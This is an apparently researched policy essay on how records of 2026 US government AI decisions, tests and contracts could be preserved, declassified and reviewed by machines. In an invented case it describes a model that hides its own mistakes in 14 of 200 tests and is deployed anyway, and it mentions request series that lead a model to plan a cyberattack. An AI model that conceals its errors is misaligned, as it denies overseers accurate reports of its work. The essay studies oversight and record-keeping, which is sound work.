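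Contracts can contain safety decisions too. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, so a customer who asks for fewer refusals is asking for weaker, or at least different, safeguards. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies and received a heavily redacted OpenAI contract, labeled "P00003", that called for "minimal refusal rates". A separate document signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

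OpenAI denies that it accepted the clause. Its spokesperson said that the released document appeared to be an earlier draft, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also calls it a draft. But Biddle had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers were marked as drafts. The Justice Department lawyer handling the case confirmed to Biddle, when he asked, that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

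OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the clause, which establishes that the Pentagon wanted it. The episode does not prove that OpenAI agreed to it, because an office could easily have released the wrong version by mistake. Anyone with access to the complete signed contract could quickly check. The public learned this much only because a news organization knew which contracts to ask for and could pay for a lawsuit or find lawyers to bring one.

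### The 2024 memorandum and the annexes

Many decisions about how spies and soldiers may use AI are supposed to follow from presidential policy, part of which is classified. President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, also known as National Security Memorandum 25, on October 24, 2024. Most of its text was public, but a classified annex covered more sensitive matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. The guidance issued with the memorandum included a public list of AI uses that were off limits to national security agencies.

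Trump's June memorandum "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance, as FedScoop's *Trump issues a new AI national security memo* also reported. Rescinding a policy does not declassify it. Under the ordinary 25-year rule, Biden's annex would be declassified on December 31, 2049, unless an agency won an exemption.

Trump's memorandum called for a new classified annex within 90 days, so by September 2026. The government has apparently not said whether it met that deadline. The memorandum also ordered a revised directive on autonomous weapons, a policy governing AI in national security systems, and standard methods for testing such systems, which agencies are to publish "where appropriate". Some of the new rules should therefore become public. But only someone with access to both annexes could tell whether the change of president removed secret restrictions, added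 some, or left them largely unchanged.

### Why officials want secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. According to the NSA, foreign intelligence services are targeting the AI companies' "models, research, and people". A detailed report on how a model broke into a test network could serve as instructions for attacking real ones. Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet are especially dangerous to reveal. The June order sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair, which could hardly work if it published each flaw on discovery. The case for secrecy is even stronger for the encryption weaknesses, because replacing encryption across the internet takes years.

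Officials can also defend classifying the threshold. A developer that knew it could tune a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn what the NSA considers dangerous.

Companies have their own secrets to protect. A developer that hands over an unreleased model exposes its most valuable property, possibly to officials who will later work for a competitor. Because the program is voluntary, a developer that does not trust the government with its trade secrets can stay out, which would leave the government knowing less about the most capable models.

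None of this explains very well why the framework has to be private. Its defenders have cited national security and said the document is still changing, according to The Daily Signal. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which favors new technology, told the outlet that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Companies that were not at the briefing may not join because they know too little about the program, and critics quoted by Nolan worried that the government was quietly giving some developers a head start. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons.

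A Semafor columnist offered a less sinister explanation, that the government has little to hide because it has barely worked out how to test these models. That is plausible for August 2026, two months after the order. The ban on classifying documents to avoid embarrassment does not apply to the framework, because it was never classified.

### Britain and China

Britain publishes more about its tests. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, regularly releases research on frontier models, and in the spring of 2026 British security officials said publicly that they had access to Mythos through it. Secrecy is stricter for Britain's intelligence agencies, which are exempt from its freedom of information law, so outsiders know little about which models they use. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that in September the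 White House asked the two companies to hold new models back from British testers until it was sure that American systems were secure. If the companies comply for long, Britain will be able to publish less. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" under the American framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). China discloses much less. Its internet regulator publishes lists of the AI services it has registered for public use, but the country's secrecy laws are broad, and its military and intelligence agencies give no regular public account of their models. Foreign researchers have to piece together what they can from purchasing notices and technical papers.

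## Will the records of today's AI decisions still exist?

A declassification board can release only what somebody wrote down and kept. The Church Committee never saw the MKULTRA files that the CIA had destroyed. Officials working on AI are now deciding what to keep, mostly under ordinary record-keeping rules.

The main rule is the Federal Records Act, which requires every agency to "make and preserve" records that adequately document its policies, decisions and essential transactions. An agency's policies must also provide for documenting substantive decisions that officials reach orally, so an official who approves a risky AI system by telephone should write down the decision.

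However, much of the information an agency holds is not a federal record. Material qualifies only if the agency made or received it under federal law or in the course of public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or have reason to, as evidence of what the government did or for the information it contains. An agency may not destroy a federal record until the National Archives has approved a records schedule, which sets how long to keep that type of record. The agency can delete other material without asking the Archives.

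### When a conversation with an AI becomes a record

On August 21, 2026, the National Archives told agencies how to apply this definition to AI. Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not "in and of itself" create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on what officials do with it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it or putting it into an agency system.

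A prompt (a user's question or instruction to the model) is likely to be a record if the agency has saved it in its own system and someone has circulated it or used it for official purposes. The model's answer is likely to be a record if the agency has saved it and used it for official business. If the exchange exists only on a company's platform, such as ChatGPT or Claude, the agency has not necessarily "received" it.

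The Archives describes an employee who asks an AI platform questions for a white paper and then changes her topic. She has switched on the platform's audit trail, which logs her questions and the answers, in case she needs to look back. The exchange is probably not a record, because she never saves it in an agency system, shares it or uses it. In another example, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. Keeping the logs does not make them records, but one employee's log becomes a record when the security department copies it for an investigation.

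This rule could deprive a later investigator of the best evidence. Suppose an analyst's log shows a model concealing a mistake, and nobody notices at the time. Because the agency has never used the log, it can treat the log as a non-record and delete it, even though the log may be the only proof of what the model did. The agency could decide to keep such logs for the information in them, but the Archives leaves that decision mainly to each agency.

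The Archives has a reasonable case for its approach. Agencies have never had to keep every rough note that an employee wrote for personal use, and the Archives treats unused AI queries the same way. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* cites an official's figure of over 3.4 million AI users across the government in May 2026. Keeping everything they typed would greatly increase the volume of records, which already slows declassification. The Archives also says that it may issue more guidance and that AI use in government is new. Agencies must keep an email or report written with AI for as long as any other email or report.

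Critics think the Archives has left agencies too much discretion. On the legal site Just Security, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". Marcum (2026) added in a social media post that there appeared to have been no opportunity to comment on the policy. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues more broadly that the public is entitled to the prompts, data and programming behind a chatbot's answer, just as it is entitled to know which people helped to make a policy.

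The coalition's demand would be very hard to meet for a commercial model, but the critics are right that the comparison with rough notes has limits. A rough note usually reflects the official's own thinking, and the official can be questioned about it later. If a model supplied the analysis, the exchange may be the only evidence of how it reached its answer. An official who relies on that answer ought to save the exchange, but if the official doesn't, nobody else may ever know.

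Rules can be stricter than the federal guidance. King County, Washington, treats both prompts and results as public records whenever they relate to county business. In August 2025, the U.S. Army (2025) told owners of its AI systems to capture and manage the records those systems generate, and to account for prompts as well as AI-written content. The federal guidance sets no such default, and some officials may read it as looser than it is. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* reported that "uses" of programs such as ChatGPT are probably not records, but the Archives had excluded only the software.

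### Which models count as records

Software, including an AI model, is a federal record when an agency writes it, pays a contractor to write it, or changes a commercial product so much that its code is unique. Ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini are therefore not records.

The models on classified networks do not fit either group well, because agencies seem mostly to adapt commercial ones. If a company retrains its model to refuse fewer military requests, it changes the weights but perhaps none of the surrounding code. The result is better seen as a new model made for the agency, which the agency should keep, though the agency could say that it had only bought a commercial product. A future investigator might want to run the old model again to check its testers' reports, but the public would not need a copy.

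### How test results could disappear by 2033

Even when AI material is clearly a federal record, the agency may have permission to destroy it within a few years. The National Archives puts records of the design, development and testing of AI systems under item 011 of its *General Records Schedule 3.1* (2019), which covers routine technology records at all agencies. The item includes project plans, test plans, risk assessments and records of development decisions. Agencies are to destroy these records five years after they replace the system with a new version, shut it down, stop funding it or no longer need it for administrative purposes, but they may keep the records longer if they need them for business.

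Suppose an intelligence agency tests an AI system in 2026, begins using it that year and replaces it in June 2028. Item 011 classes the test records as temporary, so they would never qualify for automatic declassification, and the agency may destroy them in June 2033. If they had permanent historical value, the ordinary 25-year rule would open them on December 31, 2051, more than 18 years later. The agency could already have lawfully destroyed the records if Congress created a board in 2034.

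The table shows the earliest destruction dates for other material about the same system.

| AI material | When the agency may destroy it |
|---|---|
| Design and test records | June 2033 |
| Source code and operating manuals that fall under the general rule for documentation | June 2033 |
| An audit of the system completed in June 2027 | June 2032 |
| User logs that the agency saved and used, for activity ending in June 2028 | June 2031 |
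| Prompts and drafts used to produce a later record | As soon as the later record exists |
| Records needed for less than 180 days, with no legal or financial use | When no longer needed |
| Training data that counts as a federal record | Only after the Archives approves a schedule |

These dates could come sooner for AI than for most government software, because companies often replace their models within months. The Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic's models by the end of September 2026. If it treats that change as the end of the old systems, it could destroy their development and test records starting in autumn 2031. The Archives has not said whether a routine model update counts as a new version of a system.

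Item 011 excludes "system data or content", meaning the information held in the system. According to the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.1, General Technology Management Records* (2024), archivists need to judge such information separately, by its function and purpose. An agency therefore can't use item 011 to delete the intelligence reports a model has sorted, but it could use the item to delete the test showing that the model sorted them badly.

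It is less clear whether the item should cover tests of models that an agency does not plan to adopt. The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center test companies' models as part of their mission, while the schedule covers the "general management of technology". Such tests arguably need their own schedules, and the five-year period makes little sense for them because an agency cannot replace a system it never installed. But the guidance assigns records on "the testing of AI tools or systems" to item 011 without distinguishing between the two kinds of tests, so an agency could apply the five-year rule to some of the government's most important safety evidence.

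The Archives says its general schedules do not yet cover policy documents on an agency's use of AI, or data that an agency manages separately just to train AI. An agency may not destroy these records until an approved schedule covers them. Agencies can propose their own schedules, and the Archives is considering adding both types of record to the general ones. Existing agency schedules may already cover the policy documents, especially those that senior officials created.

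The record of a senior official's approval will probably outlast the evidence behind it. A reader in 2051 might find the memo approving a model's deployment but not the test report that should have made the official hesitate.

### Who owns the White House's papers?

Several of the main AI decisions of 2026 went through the White House, including the unpublished framework for testing companies' models. The Presidential Records Act of 1978, which Congress passed after the fight over President Nixon's Watergate tapes, covers the papers of the president, the vice president and their staffs, including the National Security Council. It makes these papers public property and requires the president to document official decisions.

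A president controls the papers while in office and may discard those that no longer have value after getting the written views of the head of the Archives. If the Archives thinks Congress may be interested, it must notify Congress. The president then has to wait 60 days but can destroy the papers anyway. When the president leaves office, the Archives takes over. The public can generally request the papers after five years, or after up to 12 for categories such as national defense. For President Trump's current term, that would mean January 2034 and January 2041. Someone would still have to declassify any secrets in them.

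On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the whole Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), argues that Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists or implies, and that none of these covers the act. In the lawyers' view, Congress may seek information to help it write laws, but it may not collect a president's papers just for posterity. They also say that Congress can regulate agencies because it creates them, but that the Constitution created the presidency. They compare the act to Congress seizing the papers of Supreme Court justices.

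The lawyers also rely on history. Presidents before Nixon treated their papers as private property, and Congress often bought the papers when it wanted them. The lawyers admit that historical records were lost as a result, but call this "a recognized, but accepted, cost". The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* notes that the executive branch customarily treats such opinions as binding.

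The immediate effect was limited, because the White House counsel told staff the next day to keep preserving their papers and emails. But staff had to keep a text message only if it was the sole record of an official decision or action, or contained information not available elsewhere. The counsel encouraged them to copy any unique information into an email or memo, after which they no longer had to keep the text. He gave no instructions on records that the president or vice president created, or on how the president should dispose of records.

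A historians' group and a watchdog group sued, followed by two more organizations. On May 20, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered most White House officials to obey the act while the case continued. In his opinion, *American Historical Association et al. v. Donald Trump et al.* (2026), he found the act likely constitutional. The Constitution lets Congress make rules for property belonging to the United States, and Bates reasoned that this property includes what officials write in the course of their work.

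The government had argued that the property clause did not cover presidential papers, and that Congress could not turn a president's private property into its own. Bates replied that the Supreme Court had applied the clause to things as varied as electricity and wild animals. Congress had also claimed ownership only of future papers, before any president had acquired a right to them. He thought the burden on the president was small, since every president, including Trump in his first term, had complied for almost 50 years. In 1978, the same Justice Department office had told Congress that the bill raised "no substantial separation of powers problems".

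Bates has the better argument on ownership, because a long custom of letting presidents keep their papers does not show that Congress lacked the power to change it. The government's strongest point is that the Supreme Court has never ruled on this act. In 1977 the Court upheld an earlier law on Nixon's papers, but the Justice Department says that law was much narrower and that the Court may have been wrong.

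The order took effect on May 26 and covers the White House Office, the National Security Council and the president's advisers, according to American Oversight's *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026), a statement from one of the groups that sued. But it does not bind the president or vice president. At the hearing, the government's lawyers could not promise that Trump would notify the Archives before discarding records.

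The government appealed. In August, 25 former national security officials and seven former leaders of the Archives filed briefs supporting the act, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026). The former archivists wrote that compliance had become largely a routine information technology task. The administration told the appeals court that keeping the records is a burden and could discourage advisers from speaking honestly. Three judges heard the case on October 16 and pressed the government's lawyer to identify some limit on a president's power over official papers, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

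The case may go to the Supreme Court. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who worked in the George W. Bush administration, told NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) that Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" law on preserving records. He objected mainly to Congress's automatic access and to the presumption that the papers will become public. So a rule that only prevented the destruction of records, including those about AI, might survive even if a court rejected the rules on disclosure.

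If the government wins outright, Trump could claim the National Security Council's AI papers as his own and take them with him in January 2029. Agencies would still have copies of what they sent to or received from the White House. A board could use those copies to recover part of the record, but not discussions that stayed within the White House.

### Evidence that only the companies hold

The Federal Records Act covers even less of the records held by companies that build frontier models. A developer ordinarily owns its internal safety tests, incident reports and messages about whether to release a model, and it can delete them under its own policies.

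Material can become a federal record while a company still has it, because the Archives counts information as "made" by the government if a contractor creates it on an agency's behalf. A test that the Pentagon paid a company to run on a customized model could therefore qualify. A test that the company ran for its own purposes before selling the same model would not, even if it contained the first warning of a problem.

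The way officials examine a company's evidence can also determine whether it survives. Suppose the testers' report on the model that concealed its mistakes came from the developer. If the developer emailed it to the agency and officials used it in deciding on deployment, the agency should have a federal record. If officials read it on the company's website and took no copy, the agency may have nothing to preserve. Data that an agency must return to the vendor after training an AI system is probably not a federal record. A company and an agency could therefore agree to leave evidence with the company, which would protect the company's secrets and let the agency avoid awkward files.

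Contracts could close part of this gap without a new law. The law firm Jones Walker warns that a vendor's terms may leave an organization unable to retrieve prompts, outputs or logs. It lists what the organization may need to reconstruct a decision that involved AI: the system and its version, the information it received, its output, the controls in place, the person who reviewed the output and what happened next. An agency could require its vendors to hand over these details in a usable form, along with the safety tests for the exact version it is using. The contract could also require the vendor to keep the underlying records for a fixed period, warn the agency before deleting anything, and arrange for someone else to take the records if the vendor goes out of business.

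The government has some bargaining power, since it buys a great deal of AI. Its main deals for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were due to expire at the end of September 2026, and FedScoop reported that officials had hinted at extensions. New terms would have been a natural place for such requirements. But companies could charge more or refuse, and they would have good reason to object to handing over model weights, since a spy could then steal them from the government as well as from the company. It might be enough for the company to store the old version securely and promise not to delete it. A contract also binds only the developers that sign it, so a complete solution would need a legal power to compel companies.

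### What a preservation order would have to name

A president could order agencies to stop destroying records on AI, and Congress could require it by statute. The head of the Archives has much less power. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that when an agency head fails to act against the unlawful removal of records, the Archives can only notify Congress or ask the attorney general to step in.

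A general ban on destroying "AI records" would leave each agency to decide what the phrase meant. The Secret Service destroyed its files on Kennedy's trips before the review board had defined an assassination record. A useful order would name the systems and tests it covers, including Maven, the models on classified networks, and the NSA's and the Commerce Department's tests of companies' models. For each one, it would require a list of every version and the dates it was in use, because otherwise nobody could later tell which test reports were missing.

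The order would also have to name the offices and people it covers. At the Pentagon, these would be the Super Intelligence Office and whoever directs Maven. At the White House, they would be the National Security Council and the staff who negotiated the testing framework. Each office would need one official responsible for the files, and each successor would have to sign for them on taking over.

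The order would then have to suspend several destruction rules, most urgently item 011, along with the rules for audits, user logs, software and documentation, and the two that allow agencies to destroy short-lived records and drafts. It would have to cover logs, prompts and messages whether or not an agency considers them federal records, since officials could otherwise delete them without violating the order. Keeping every log from millions of users would be wasteful, so the order could limit this requirement to the named systems and to ordinary users' logs that show a safety incident.

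Some documents are already known well enough to request by name. They include the classified annexes to the 2024 and 2026 presidential memorandums, each draft of the testing framework, the signed version of the Pentagon's OpenAI contract, and the reports that agency heads must write when they make an exception for a blacklisted company. The order should also cover any record of a request that a company delay, change or withdraw a model, including text messages on personal phones.

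The order could direct agencies to collect copies of material that only a company holds, wherever their contracts allow it, and to ask the company in writing to keep the rest. A company could refuse, but the agency would have a record of what it asked for and when. Agencies should also keep every notice recording the destruction of AI files. The Clinton administration found this impractical for the whole government, but the number of notices should be manageable for a short list of named systems.

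## Could AI records be opened without spreading dangerous know-how?

An order that preserved every file on a secret AI program would also preserve material that nobody should publish. The files on one system might include the model's weights, a working method for breaking into a power company's computers, and an official's memo approving the system. A board could release the memo and withhold the rest if its staff could identify the dangerous parts and judge when each would become safe to release.

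### What each kind of record gives away

The periods in this table are rough estimates, because no government appears to have opened the files of a frontier AI program yet.

| Record | What an outsider could do with it | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model or search it for flaws | A few years for a commercial model; indefinitely if an agency trained it on secrets |
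| Training methods | Build a similar model more cheaply | Two to five years |
| Scores on tests for biological or cyber danger | Learn what the model could do | About two years, or until the agency replaces the model |
| Questions and answers from biological tests | Get help making a pathogen | Indefinitely |
| Unpatched weaknesses, and cyber tests that exploit them | Break into computers | Until the owners have installed a repair |
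| Intelligence sources | Find and punish a person | The person's lifetime, sometimes longer |
| Names of junior staff and contractors | Recruit, threaten or hack them | Usually until they leave secret work |
| Who decided what | Judge the decision | About two years, or until the government admits that the system exists |

A commercial model's weights soon lose most of their value to a spy. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. A foreign government that obtained a 2026 model in 2030 would probably gain little that it could not download. But a model that an agency has retrained on intelligence reports may reproduce passages from them, and a foreign intelligence service could use a copy of the model to practice deceiving the version still in use.

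Training methods are mainly commercial secrets, and few stay exclusive for long, because developers learn them from published papers and by hiring one another's staff.

An AI file can expose a source indirectly. If testers tried a model on real intercepted messages, a single test question might reveal whose telephone the agency was tapping. Similarly, other details can identify a person whose name has been removed. When the Assassination Records Review Board protected a CIA officer's name, it also removed home addresses, birth dates and job titles that would have identified the officer. A job title alone would often identify someone on a team of five testers.

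The record of who decided what is usually the most embarrassing part of the file but the least dangerous to release. Releasing it reveals a real secret mainly when the deployment is secret, as with the nuclear weapons the United States kept in allied countries.

### Why many capability secrets age fast

An agency might object to releasing even a test score, because it could show an adversary how capable American systems are. That objection weakens quickly as the same score becomes cheaper to reach. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

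In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. In early 2025, a rival could have learned something useful from a secret report that some model had reached that score. The same report would have been less useful by the middle of 2026, when anyone could buy that performance.

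The decline slows from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The estimate rests on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. It also depends on models that companies sell, so an agency whose model could do something no commercial model could would have a better case for hiding the score, at least until commercial models caught up.

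Falling computing prices make some records more dangerous with age. Suppose testers found a series of requests that led a model to plan a cyberattack, using $1,000 of computing. A reader who obtained the series two years later might repeat the attack for about $6, if the same requests worked on newer models.

Knowledge useful for making pathogens is the clearest exception to fast aging, because a virus does not become safer as computing becomes cheaper. Even if cheap future models are trained on the same biology, a test file may reveal more than they would. Developers train public models to refuse requests for help making pathogens, while the file may contain full answers and experts' notes on which ones were right. The notes could be the most dangerous pages, because an untrained person cannot otherwise tell a working method from a plausible mistake. A board should set no release date for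 the answers or the notes and treat them like early nuclear bomb designs, which remain secret as Restricted Data.

Whether a software weakness is safe to disclose depends more on when it was repaired than on how old the record is. A flaw in a phone app may be harmless a few months after its developer fixes it, but a flaw in a dam's control equipment can remain usable for decades if nobody replaces the equipment. In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board recommended that officials mark short-lived operational secrets as they create them, so that the records open without further review once the operation is over. Agencies could similarly mark records of a weakness for release once it is repaired, though somebody would have to confirm that users had installed the repair. It is harder to tell when a weakness in an AI model has stopped being dangerous, because a trick that works on one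 model may also work on its successor.

### An invented file, part by part

The following case is invented. In March 2027 an intelligence agency wants to put a commercial model on a classified network to sort intercepted messages. A contractor tests whether the model admits its mistakes, using 200 questions based on real intercepts. The model conceals a mistake on 14 of them, above the agency's limit of 2. A test engineer writes a dissent asking for a delay. The deputy director approves the model anyway, on condition that analysts check one message in twenty.

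| Part of the file | 2029 (2 years) | 2037 (10 years) | 2052 (25 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision memo | Open, with the deputy director's name, reasons and conditions; "intelligence task" replaces the job the model did | Job opens, but not whose messages the agency intercepted | Open in full, unless a source or method still needs protection |
| Dissent | Open; "Test Engineer 1" replaces the author's name | Name opens, unless the author still does secret work | Open in full |
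| Score summary | Open: 14 failures against a limit of 2 | Already open | Already open |
| Test questions | Closed; "200 questions based on intelligence reports" appears in their place | Open, without details that would identify a source or target | Open, except where a source is still at risk |
| Contractor's name | "Contractor A" | Open, unless the firm still tests secret systems | Open |

The deputy director might have written, "I approve the model for sorting the Ruritanian army's messages, although Dunmore Testing found 14 concealed errors." In 2029, readers would instead see, "I approve the model for [intelligence task], although [Contractor A] found 14 concealed errors." They would not learn whom the agency was listening to, but they could see that the deputy director knew about the errors.

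The agency would probably object most to releasing the score. It could argue that if the Ruritanian army knew the model hid mistakes in 7% of its tests, the army might try to confuse the model. This argument would be strong in 2029 if the agency still used the model, but much weaker if the agency had replaced it in 2028. The replacement could have the same fault, so a board might reasonably ask to see the replacement's test results before ruling. If the board then withheld the score, it could still publish that the model had failed by a wide margin.

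Under the ordinary 25-year rule, the file would be due for opening at the end of 2052 if the agency had kept it as a permanent record. A board would therefore contribute mainly through the releases in 2029 and 2037, when most of the people involved would still be alive and could answer questions.

If the contractor had instead tested whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, the questions and answers would stay closed in 2052 and afterwards. The rest of the record could open on much the same dates. Readers could still learn that the model failed, what the dissenting engineer recommended, and who overruled the engineer.

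### Sixty thousand records in three hours

The Kennedy board dealt with about 60,000 records in four years, including those that agencies released without a vote. An AI program can produce that many in an afternoon. In September 2026, Pentagon official James Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). If each of the half million had one exchange with a model per day, the platform would log 60,000 exchanges in less than three hours. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026) gives a higher user count. The department's staff have also built 100,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own and can fill a log without anyone typing.

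This material comes largely from office work, and no board would want most of it. But Mazol said the Pentagon would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, where some of the logs would matter if agencies keep them. No staff could read AI logs at the rate the Kennedy board's search for new records required. According to the Assassination Records Review Board's *Executive Summary*, its staff reviewed hundreds of documents for every one they located and added to the collection.

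Decisions are much rarer than exchanges. If, for illustration, the government made 1,000 decisions to deploy, restrict or withdraw a model, and each left 60 documents, a board would face 60,000 records, as many as the Kennedy board did. A board would be wise to start with the decision files and ask for logs only when a file mentions an incident or a failed test.

Even then, reviewers would need help from machines, because the board's work would compete with everything else awaiting review. In 2023 the State Department's declassification reviewers could process at most eight million pages a year. At that rate, the Pentagon's backlog, about 140 million pages on paper alone, would take more than 17 years to review.

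### The State Department's cables

The best published evidence on machine-assisted review comes from the State Department. Jeffery Charlston, who ran the department's review program, described its use of the method in a 2023 article for the American Historical Association. Diplomatic cables were a good place to start because they have a consistent format and the department had years of human decisions from which software could learn. Data scientists trained the software on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on cables from 1997. Reviewers then went through a sample of the 1998 cables by hand, and data scientists used the results to retrain the software for new topics and current sensitivities.

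The software then sorted all 121,536 classified cables from 1998 in 20 minutes, a job that would have taken the review team a year. It marked 72,891 as needing no further protection by the department and 1,427 as needing continued secrecy. It could not classify the other 47,218, or 39%. Some of these were ambiguous even to experts, and the software had trouble with others because they contained another agency's information. Charlston estimated that the project had cut the labor of reviewing cables by more than 60%, counting the data scientists' time.

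By June 2024 the software had cut the number of cables people had to read by 80%, according to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). Development cost about $400,000, Federal News Network reported, or less than a dollar for each of the 450,000 cables the software had reviewed by then.

The National Security Archive's *Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program* (2023) repeats officials' claim that the software is 97 to 99% as accurate as human reviewers. Charlston's figures are more informative because he separated decisions to release from decisions to withhold. In the 1997 test, the software was right 99.29% of the time when it marked a cable for release, but only 81.43% when it marked one to stay secret. The department had designed it to be overprotective.

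If those rates held for 1998, the software wrongly cleared about 520 cables and wrongly withheld about 265 before anyone checked its work. The wrongly cleared cables would be about three in ten of the sensitive ones it sorted. Its overall accuracy was still high because so few cables were sensitive. A program that cleared every cable in that group would have been right almost 98% of the time.

"Right" in these figures means that the software made the same decision as human reviewers, who are often wrong. Software trained on the decisions of overcautious reviewers will make the same overcautious decisions faster.

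### The Pentagon's pilot

The Pentagon now wants AI to help decide what becomes secret. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools developed by the Air Force. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that a small deployment would begin within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which officials have traditionally made themselves. The department was rolling out the system by late November, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

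The Air Force mainly wants ACME to move information to commanders faster, but the system is also supposed to manage declassification rules, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. An earlier Air Force project, Battering Ram, converts written classification guides into rules a computer can apply and detects where the guides contradict policy. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025) adds that Battering Ram can generate the evidence for a decision. Such tools could help a future board a great deal. If every secret paragraph carried a machine-readable reason for its classification from the day it was written, the board's staff could search for paragraphs whose reasons had expired.

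The pilot is not yet evidence that the approach works. The Pentagon did not immediately tell reporters which AI models it would use, and it appears to have published no accuracy figures. The pilot also seems more ambitious than the Pentagon's advisers had in mind two years earlier. ARLIS (2024), a research laboratory that studied declassification for the Pentagon, argued that the work "must remain" centered on people and that technology could only assist them.

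### Two kinds of error

Reviewers can err by releasing a page that should stay secret or by withholding one that should be open. Nobody can undo a harmful release. It may expose a source or help someone build a weapon, and a serious case could lead Congress to slow down all declassification, as it did after the nuclear mistakes of the 1990s. Wrongly withholding a page usually does less damage, and the government can still release it later. But outsiders who cannot see the page cannot point out that it is harmless, so the mistake may last for decades.

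It is therefore sensible to set the software to withhold when in doubt, as the State Department did, provided people check what it withholds. The department's reviewers check every such decision, which is manageable when the software marks only about 1% of cables to stay secret. Reviewers of AI safety files could have far more to check, because those files are full of technical detail about dangerous capabilities and cautious software might withhold most of the important ones.

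Training software on past classification decisions would make this worse. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) used machine learning to study nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s and found that high-level communications were more likely to be classified. Software that learned this pattern might treat a senior official's involvement as a sign of danger and withhold the messages that show who made a decision.

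Some harmful releases are unavoidable at this scale. Experts on a panel described in the Public Interest Declassification Board's report thought the government and the public would have to accept some errors. Even "six sigma" accuracy, an engineering standard of 3.4 errors per million, could mean thousands of mistakes a year.

### Harmless pieces that combine

A page that is safe by itself can also become dangerous when read with another. The Assassination Records Review Board refused to let agencies withhold information just because it might someday fit into a larger picture, but it did withhold some information because of specific combinations. CIA code words began with two letters that stood for a place, such as "AM" for Cuba. The board generally released whole code words for Cuba and Mexico City, but in its less important files it hid the two letters if the code word appeared beside a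 true name it had already released.

An AI board could apply the same standard. An agency worried about a record being combined with another document would have to identify that document and explain what the two revealed together. Agencies would often meet this standard for biological tests. Each question might cover one harmless textbook step, while the full set, in order, outlined a dangerous procedure, so the board would need to judge the set as a whole.

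AI has made it much easier to combine documents. A member of the same 2024 panel had heard of people using AI to fill gaps in redacted documents. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that faster declassification under ACME could help an adversary infer secrets from separate releases. A spy can investigate an AI model's good guess about a deleted word, even though the guess isn't proof.

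Substitute language makes withheld names easier to guess. If "Contractor A" means the same firm in every file, a historian or a foreign intelligence service can follow its work across the government. One clue, such as a contract notice published in the same week as a test, could then identify the firm in every file. A board could limit the damage by using a different label for the firm in each program, though this would make its work harder for historians to trace.

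Before a release, cleared staff could also give a capable model the proposed text and everything already public, ask it to reconstruct the redacted passages, and compare its guesses with the originals. If the guesses were close, the board would delete more. A better model might still succeed ten years later, when the text could no longer be withdrawn.

### Why people must check samples

The State Department could train its cable-review software on years of human decisions, but no comparable decisions exist for AI records. A board's members would have to decide the first cases themselves, as the Kennedy board did when it argued over every deletion, before software could learn to review AI records by their rules.

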